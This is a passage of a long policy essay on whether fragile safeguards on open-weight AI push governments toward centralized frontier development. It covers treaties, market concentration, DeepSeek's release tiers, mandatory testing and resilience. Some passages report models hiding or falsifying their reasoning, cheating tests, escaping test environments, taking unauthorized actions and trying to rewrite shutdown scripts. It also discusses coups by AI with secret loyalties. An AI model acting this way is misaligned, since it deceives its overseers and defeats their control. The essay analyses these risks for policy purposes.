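Some proposals do call for the stricter controls that step 5 predicts. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. A smaller, unmonitored cluster could not easily exceed the cap, because even 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach it.

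The draft treaty also accounts for training becoming more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would fit under the computing cap in just over four years. The cap alone would therefore leak, so the treaty would also prohibit some research from the start, including work that makes training much more efficient.

They worry mainly about a superhuman AI that nobody can control, with misuse as one of several further dangers. Making refusals impossible to remove would not address their main concern, so this plan is not an example of fragile safeguards leading to stricter control. The plan also doesn't lead to step 6, because the treaty's cap would stop frontier development for everyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. States would gain great power over computing and research, but no company would get a monopoly on frontier development.

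A different plan from 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would have created a monopoly on purpose by making a single international institution the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. The two plans would need much the same inspections and chip controls, but they differ in whether the states that run those controls exempt a developer of their own.

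## Step 6: whether such controls end in monopoly

According to step 6, only one or a few developers could operate under strict controls on chips, training and users. A few companies already lead frontier AI without such controls, mainly because frontier development is expensive. Strict controls would probably remove many of the developers just behind them, especially those that publish weights, but there is little evidence that the controls would leave only one company. Officials have also gained more say over what the leading companies release.

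### What it costs to lead

A developer pays a large fixed cost to pre-train a model and then very little for each answer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that this favors the developer with the most customers, because it can spread the fixed cost over more sales. The same model can also plan holidays and check code, so its owner doesn't have to pay for pre-training again in each new market.

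The fixed cost is rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the factor at 3.5. In three years, $130 million would grow to about $1.8 billion at the slower rate and $5.6 billion at the faster. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski also puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

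Developers also have to run their models and pay for experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build.

Rising costs don't have to reduce the number of developers if the market grows as quickly. Let *M* be what all customers together pay in a year beyond the cost of running the models, and *F* the yearly fixed cost of staying at the frontier. In the long run, the market can support about

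N = M / F

developers. With invented figures of $40 billion for *M* and $8 billion for *F*, there is room for five. Suppose *F* then grows 3.5 times a year. If *M* triples each year, there will be room for only three developers after two years, but if *M* quadruples, there will be room for six. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

They also describe how a company with a better model than its rivals could increase its lead by using that model to write code and run research for the next one. If this feedback were strong enough, it could end in a monopoly without help from regulators. The network effects that helped build social media monopolies are weaker here, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

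### Who is near the frontier in late 2026

So far no developer has gained a lasting lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

That ranking, now called Arena, relies on users who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If one model scores Δ points more than another, the chance that a user prefers it is

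P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In late November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. Meta was fourth and Anthropic seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488 points. Kimi K3 was closer to the top than 22nd place sounds, because a 39-point gap means users would prefer Google's model to it only about 56% of the time.

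Votes measure what users like, and harder tests separate the models more. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score, 58, on its index of coding, science and office work. Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models, Google's best scored 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 46. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests, so the new tests account for some of the increase. Two weeks later, Google led the same index with 60 points, one ahead of Anthropic, and Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*).

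A gap in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months in general ability since January 2026. In hacking, they trail by 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7 (Epoch AI).

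Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take turns in the lead. Meta is close behind them on some measures, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the largest known AI data center. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are some months behind. Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France also publish model weights, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

These followers can survive because following is much cheaper than leading. If the cost of a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, one built seven months ago cost about 48% as much as one built now. Since then, the computing needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of about 1.8 (at the rate used for step 5), and each dollar buys about 1.26 times as much computing. Matching that older model today would therefore cost about a fifth as much as building a new frontier model (0.48 / (1.8 × 1.26) ≈ 0.21).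 A developer that distills a rival's model might pay even less.

But followers earn much less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. The market is far more concentrated by revenue than by ability, which is why Sacks could call the two American labs a duopoly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the standard warning that a concentrated market may mean that efficient companies have won customers, and doesn't prove that they can overcharge. The leaders are limited in what they can charge when customers can switch to a model four months older at a fraction of the price. Controls that removed those older models would also remove that limit on prices.

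### How rules shut developers out

The simplest way is through fixed costs. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million on testing, security and paperwork, whatever the size of the model. The table compares that law with one that exempts projects costing less than $100 million.

| Cost of the project | Added cost, no exemption | Added cost, exemption below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 0% |
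| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the law's $10 million cost doubles the price of the smallest project and hardly affects the largest. Anthropic spends that much on computing in a little over two hours. The exemption spares small developers, but the burden is then heaviest for those just above the threshold, who are the most likely future rivals of the leaders. A developer planning a $105 million model would save $16 million by stopping at $99 million. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this kind of threshold a regulatory cliff. Who has to pay also changes as the frontier moves. If the frontier costs $100 million when the law passes, only the leaders pay. If that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $1.2 billion after two years, and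 the leaders then pay less than 1% extra while followers who have just reached $100 million pay 10%.

Waiting for a license can cost an entrant far more than the tests. An entrant that spends $50 million a month on staff and chips would spend $300 million during a six-month review, before its first sale. An established company would keep selling its previous model in the meantime. The wait matters more when models age quickly, and six months is longer than the average lag between closed and open-weight models.

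Some duties can exclude a developer however much money it has. A law requiring developers to check every user's identity, or to withdraw a model on request, would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because nobody can do either for a model that others have downloaded. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about liability for other people's modifications, which developers can largely prevent only if they keep their models closed. Of the controls that step 5 predicts, checks on users would concentrate the industry most, though a developer could stay in business by no longer publishing its weights.

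The last way is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* applies this to AI, warning that licensing would give the licensed companies even more influence over policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning Washington about open weights, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that they stand to gain from these warnings. Their financial interest doesn't make the warnings false. One way to judge them is by whether a proposed rule would also burden the company proposing it. A rule against only open weights would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Mandatory testing of all capable models, which Amodei supports, would cost Anthropic money as well, though it could afford this more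 easily than a newcomer could.

### Evidence from other regulated markets

Economists have measured such effects after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

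The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. A market of five equal companies has an index of 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. A 17% rise takes this to 0.234, equivalent to about 4.3 equal companies, which is a noticeable change but far from a monopoly. By the end of 2018, the overall number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study compares the same sites before and after the law, so other events could have contributed, but the drop within a single week is hard to explain without the law.

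*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) found a larger and longer-lasting effect on phone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of them, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. The researchers estimate that losing so many attempts eventually reduced the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

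Cement is more like frontier AI in one respect, because a few companies run very expensive plants. Stephen Ryan, in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), used data on American plants to model how companies decide to enter, expand or leave. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made entering the industry much more expensive. Ryan estimates the resulting loss to the cement market at $810 million to $3.2 billion, before counting the benefits of cleaner air. A simpler calculation of compliance costs would show existing producers losing money, but in Ryan's model they gained because the law kept competitors out.

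The GDPR results do not transfer directly to AI. Websites could choose among many small suppliers, some of which could barely afford a lawyer, while a frontier developer already employs many. But AI customers could react as websites did. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because they feared fines and familiar companies seemed safer. A bank that feared liability for an AI model might likewise choose OpenAI over a startup. Korinek and Vipra note that the GDPR's limits on sharing data may also favor companies that already have the most data. The cement study suggests looking at how much a rule raises the cost of entry, since existing companies' compliance costs can be misleading. The European Commission has been able to enforce its AI duties only since August 2026, too recently for a comparable study of AI.

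None of these rules left only one company in its market. They favored large companies over small ones, and a rule requiring official permission for each new model would probably do so more strongly.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI can also become more concentrated because developers choose to keep their best models to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions said employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to keep training new ones at all.

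Fragile safeguards have delayed releases before. In April Anthropic held back Mythos Preview until it had safeguards that could control the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was out by late October. In both cases, worry about misuse limited who could use a model, without any law requiring it. But these were closed models, and the delays lasted only months.

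Meta made a similar decision in 2025, when it delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed, citing "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier. These decisions are private versions of step 4, though a company with a valuable model also has commercial reasons to sell access instead of giving the model away. By 2026 Meta was planning to publish weights again.

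The main cause of the November debate was the difficulty of controlling the models themselves, not fragile safeguards against misuse. Mills's sources said the newest models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. If nobody could jailbreak a model or remove its refusals, Anthropic could probably have released Mythos Preview in April, but a model that deceives its own developers would still be dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

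Internal models may still concentrate power. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called this a routine part of research. If such a model speeds up work on its successor, the feedback that Korinek and Vipra describe has begun, and comparisons of public models understate how far ahead the leaders are. Keeping a model internal also prevents rivals from distilling it.

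Competition limits how long companies can withhold their best models. If the American leaders stopped releasing models and the open-weight developers kept up their pace, open models would match the best public ones in about four months. The leaders would then lose customers unless they released something better. Companies could do this for much longer if they all agreed to, or if a government removed the competitors.

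### The deliberate case for one project

Some people would choose centralization on its merits. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to AGI.

The first advantage is less racing. Companies that fear losing their lead have a reason to skimp on safety, and one company's restraint may achieve little. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over military uses. A single project would have no Western rivals to overtake it if it paused at a dangerous moment. Forethought expects the gain to be smaller than it looks, because regulation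 could also slow a race between companies. Competitors also expose each other's failures and publish safety research to look responsible.

A single Western project would still have a rival in China. Pooling chips might give the project a longer lead and more time for caution. But it might also frighten Beijing into merging its own developers and speeding up, or make it politically harder for Washington to slow down a project created to win. Forethought does not know which effect would be stronger.

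The second advantage is security. One project has fewer networks to protect and could rely on government protection, so its weights would be harder to steal. But it would attract more determined attacks, and a very large project might employ more people who could leak something than several small projects combined.

Whether one project is safer than several depends on the kind of failure. Suppose five projects each have an independent 2% chance a year of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A single project with a 5% chance would be safer, because one theft is enough for the weights to spread. If the 5% is instead the chance that a project's model fails when hospitals need it, five projects are much safer, because hospitals can switch to another model. This advantage shrinks if the developers share a weakness, as they may, but in a market with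 one model, all users are exposed to the same weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology warns that one security flaw could then affect thousands of applications, and one biased hiring model could reject the same applicant everywhere.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed plan for a monopoly. The United States would found the project with eight allies and hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban all frontier training elsewhere and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. Major decisions, including any release of weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founder could shut down the data centers, and the weights would exist only in encrypted parts split among the founders.

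Most of the reasons for this plan concern racing, loss of control and the danger of one country dominating the rest, but fragile safeguards also matter. The draft treaty requires "secure" AI, defined partly as models that nobody can realistically alter into unsafe ones. No open-weight model meets that condition today, so the project could hardly publish its weights under the treaty. In this plan, tamper-resistant training would allow wider access, as the six-step argument implies, but the monopoly on development would remain because its main purpose is to give the developer time.

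Forethought has also described a narrower version, in which an international project would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that does AI research, and leave useful ones such as forecasting to others. It is uncertain whether anyone can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

### The case against one project

Forethought's 2024 note tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power too much. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI or the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would probably merge closely with the American government. A charter could require it to share access and submit to checks, but its leaders could break these rules once they were powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors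 has to keep selling good products or lose its customers.

The 2026 plan, also from Forethought, again tentatively favors an international project over the realistic alternatives. Much of the project's advantage comes from the votes and shutdown switches that would let other countries restrain the United States. Those restraints would have to work even though the United States would hold a majority of the votes and half of the data centers.

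The worst outcome would be a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also at Forethought, point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. An AI workforce could replace them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities such as advanced hacking. A single project would make the last two more likely, because no other project would match its abilities and few outsiders could examine its models.

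Fragile safeguards make this problem worse. A developer might train its model to refuse to help with a coup, but an insider with the weights can remove those refusals as easily as a stranger who has downloaded the weights. Step 1 is usually an argument for keeping weights away from the public, but it also means that a central project's refusals can't restrain the people who control its weights. Encrypting the weights in parts, as the 2026 plan proposes, would help by requiring several governments to agree before anyone could change them.

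The leading companies also can't reliably contain their own models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have seen models escape from test environments, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A monopoly would stop other developers from making such mistakes but would not make its own models easier to control. If its overseers were wrong about a model, no independent developer with similar technology could show them the error.

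Konwinski worries about a milder form of private control. In Konwinski's account, Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently weaken its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Users had other models to turn to, which probably made their complaints more effective.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, accepts that larger models need ever more money and computing, but denies that this settles who should control them. It compares today's fears with the McCarthy period, when Soviet spies were real but the response restricted freedom too much. The comparison is useful against demands for perfect safety, but it is weaker if the strongest form of step 3 is true, because no spy could have killed as many people as an engineered virus.

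### Few firms under closer direction

In late 2026, a few companies lead frontier AI, and at least half a dozen other developers are within about a year of them. Strict controls would probably reduce the number of these followers. A monopoly would require something more, such as one company's AI improving itself faster than any rival could match, or a government merging the leading developers.

The government's direction of AI companies has increased without any change in the number of companies. The suspension of Fable 5 ended with Anthropic promising officials early access to its strongest models. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that, soon after that dispute, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. A government can direct a handful of closed developers with a letter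 or a request. It would have more trouble directing fifty, or controlling models that anyone can download, so an oligopoly makes state direction easier.

The strength of step 6 therefore depends on what "centralization" means. As the first section showed, fragility adds *c* × (1 − *b*) to the chance of centralization, where *c* is the chance that steps 3 to 6 hold and *b* is the chance of centralization from other causes. If centralization means a few firms, *b* is already close to 1, so fragile safeguards can add little. If it means one firm, they could add much more, but *c* is small because none of the controls examined here would leave only one of the leading firms. If it means state direction, fragile safeguards have already contributed to it through a jailbreak of a closed model, without the restrictions on open weights that step 4 predicts.

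## Policies that deal with fragile safeguards without centralizing development

Fragile safeguards don't force governments to centralize AI if even one alternative works. Developers can hold back only the models that fail a test, and governments can make such tests compulsory. Governments can also prepare for attacks, punish people who misuse models, and fund more developers. All of these policies assume that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and aim to keep that from making centralization necessary. Together they look adequate against fraud and most cyberattacks. An engineered disease would be harder to handle, because the defenses take years to build.

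### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models people may download. It intends to keep publishing weights. But it will approve each model separately for download and for hosted use through its own website or programming interface, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore judge a model safe enough to host but never release its weights.

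The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights, so someone who runs the weights on their own servers runs the model without those filters. In November the safety organization Concordia AI reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek grades each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. If the model is meant for download, they test it with the service-level protections off. They then compare it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the three resulting tiers.

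- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to certain "red lines", reduce the risk (preferably with measures that still work after release), test without filters and consider a release in stages. Its ethics committee must then approve.
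- **L3:** The model at least matches the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines.

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores its danger in each area from 0 to 100. The figures are invented, and the company actually relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
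|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 68 | L2 |
| Chemistry and biology | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Manipulation | 55 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

DeepSeek grades each area separately. This model's manipulation and loss-of-control risks wouldn't prevent the company from publishing it, but the committee would have to approve publication because of its hacking ability. DeepSeek couldn't offer the model for download because of its biology capabilities, however average it is in other areas. The company could still host the model with filters on biological questions if it separately approved that use.

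It could also change the model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that when the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. If developers retrained the model on data with less biology and its score fell to 55, it would be L2 in that area, and the committee could approve it. If the score fell to 45, it would be L1.

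DeepSeek could get the same result by waiting. Suppose that eight months later the leading closed model scores 85 in biology and a rival has published weights that score 74. The original model, still at 72, is now L1, even though it can help someone make a pathogen as well as before. Releasing a model adds little marginal risk if a similarly dangerous one is already available, but this approach lets the least careful publisher set the limit for everyone else. OpenAI's researchers described the same weakness in their own tests of gpt-oss. 程 reports that DeepSeek will also record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk. That total could justify stopping even an L1 release, but DeepSeek would decide when it had become too high.

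Most of DeepSeek's decisions would probably fall in L2. A flagship model is supposed to beat the strongest open-weight rival, so it will rarely be L1 in everything. It will also rarely be L3 while open-weight models trail closed ones by several months. The ethics committee therefore matters more than the strict-sounding rule at the top. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models independent of those who release them. It also promises to publish a summary of the results and its reasons with each model, but not the full analysis of the safety margin.

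DeepSeek therefore judges itself under its AI risk management policy. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. On 4 December, one day after publication, the policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek may have removed it only to make a correction, but nobody can hold a company to a policy that it can withdraw at any time.

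DeepSeek's testers will also underestimate the danger of any model that refuses often unless they remove its trained refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Switching off the filters shows what an ordinary user of the weights would get, but an attacker would remove the refusals too.

With these reservations, the policy is an alternative to step 4. It restricts individual models instead of open weights in general, and it doesn't limit who may train a model, so it doesn't lead to step 6. DeepSeek pays for the tests and loses some of the popularity that free downloads bring, though it can charge for a model it only hosts. Users who need to keep data on their own machines have to use an older or weaker model.

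The policy's main limit is that it binds only one company. As Özcan and colleagues point out, another developer can publish a model that the first considers too dangerous. They propose industry-wide tiers in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but attackers could still use models from any developer that does not.

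### Mandatory testing

A government can close part of that gap by testing every highly capable model itself. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests for hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). The tests would cover both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Amodei wants the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and objects to deciding this in advance.

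Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* explains how a government could enforce this. A model from any country could enter the American market if it passed the tests, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. China would have little basis to object in principle, because it already makes foreign and domestic developers submit public models for screening, though mainly for political content. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have the government's testing center, CAISI, run a network of approved private auditors.

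Another route starts with voluntary standards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, can issue guidelines but can't make them binding. NIST's security guidelines for sensitive government information began as voluntary guidelines before the government wrote them into defense contracts. Cloud companies might adopt standards for AI models to reassure their customers, and federal buyers could then require them. The article estimates that CAISI would have enough capacity for regular testing with $60 million a year, which is about what Anthropic has recently spent on computing every 13 hours.

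Whether testing avoids centralization depends on what a model must do to pass. If it had to keep its refusals after tampering, every current open-weight model would fail, and the test would amount to a ban on open weights. Most would pass if testers instead measured what a model with its safeguards removed adds to existing tools. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes measuring jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this standard would remove much of the cheap competition that the American leaders face. An explicit aim of the article is to hold back Chinese developers, which is different from preventing misuse.

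David Sacks objects to any such regulator, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American motor vehicle offices known for long lines. He predicted that models would queue for approval while China, without the same constraints, moved ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also thinks Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

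A simple model from queueing theory shows when he would be right about delays. If λ models arrive each month and the testers can handle μ, the average time from submission to result is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

provided that arrivals and testing times vary randomly and there is one queue. Suppose the testers can handle ten models a month. If 9.5 arrive, the average wait is two months, which is a long time in an industry where models age in less than a year. If an exemption for weaker models reduces arrivals to four, the wait falls to about five days. A bigger budget raises μ and has a similar effect. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 within days, so speed is possible. But CAISI also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, and the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months. More testers would not have fixed that.

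In the post that prompted Sacks's "DMV" remark, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. These exemptions address the complaint about startups well, but they do less for developers just behind the leaders, such as Moonshot or Mistral, which would need approval for their best models and have less money to spend while they wait.

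Exemptions also leave whoever runs the tests able to refuse or delay the strongest models. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how a government may use such power without publishing its reasons. Kahn's reply to Sacks, that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, doesn't address this risk, because no official can do much damage by favoring one restaurant over another. A safer testing law would require published criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let developers appeal to a court.

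Mandatory testing narrows step 4 to the models that fail. Developers and taxpayers pay for the tests. Step 5 stays mostly intact, because a model that fails an American test can still be published on a foreign website. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept, but no such agency exists. The European Union has had enforceable testing duties since August 2026, while the American framework is voluntary and still leaves out open models.

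### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Both policies described so far try to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put more effort into making those abilities less useful to attackers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They developed the case against the alternative, nonproliferation, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute.

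Nuclear nonproliferation was expensive but workable, they argue, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Chip controls may preserve a country's lead, but they can't keep a capability from the public when open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A government determined to keep it scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, then research. If these restrictions were the main defense, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them, and society would be unprepared for the capabilities they had held back.

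This is the slope of steps 4 and 5, described by two people who want to avoid it. They ask anyone who proposes a restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They don't oppose all controls. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they consider limits on chip exports a modest measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from cybersecurity. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at installing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Free programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders now rely on them. The comparison is weaker for current models, which can find a flaw and also carry out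 much of the attack that exploits it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids most exposed.

Governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money, and cooperation between agencies and thousands of organizations. An order to a few AI companies needs only a decision by the executive branch, and it puts the burden on the companies that created the problem. This supports the argument for centralization when it is read as a prediction of what governments will probably do. A government may restrict AI because that is easier, even when it would get more safety by helping hospitals update their computers.

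Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 licensing plan, has also argued for resilience. He co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argued that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants society to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as secure software, better ventilation and early detection of disease. He argues that people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector, so power can stay spread out. Switzerland, for example, could stay decentralized more easily than a country on an open plain because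 it has mountains.

Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralized defense, does not think defense will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he supported liability rules and, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. He is worried about superintelligent AI, however, rather than models with their safeguards removed.

### Adaptation buffers

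In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine resilience with some delay. She was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists through tracked chips, secured weights and model safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that some people will try, but she disagrees that indefinite nonproliferation is the answer.

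Toner distinguishes policies with a frontier target from policies with a fixed-capability target. The first kind follows the most advanced models, which need ever more computing and remain easy to find. The second tries to keep people from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. That ability keeps getting cheaper after it first appears. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, so controls aimed at it must grow more invasive and will still become less effective.

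Instead, governments should use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the period between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and its becoming widely available. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases for a while, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If L is the lag between closed and open-weight models, W is the warning before the first closed model appears, and A is the time that a defense takes, society is exposed for

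E = A − (L + W)

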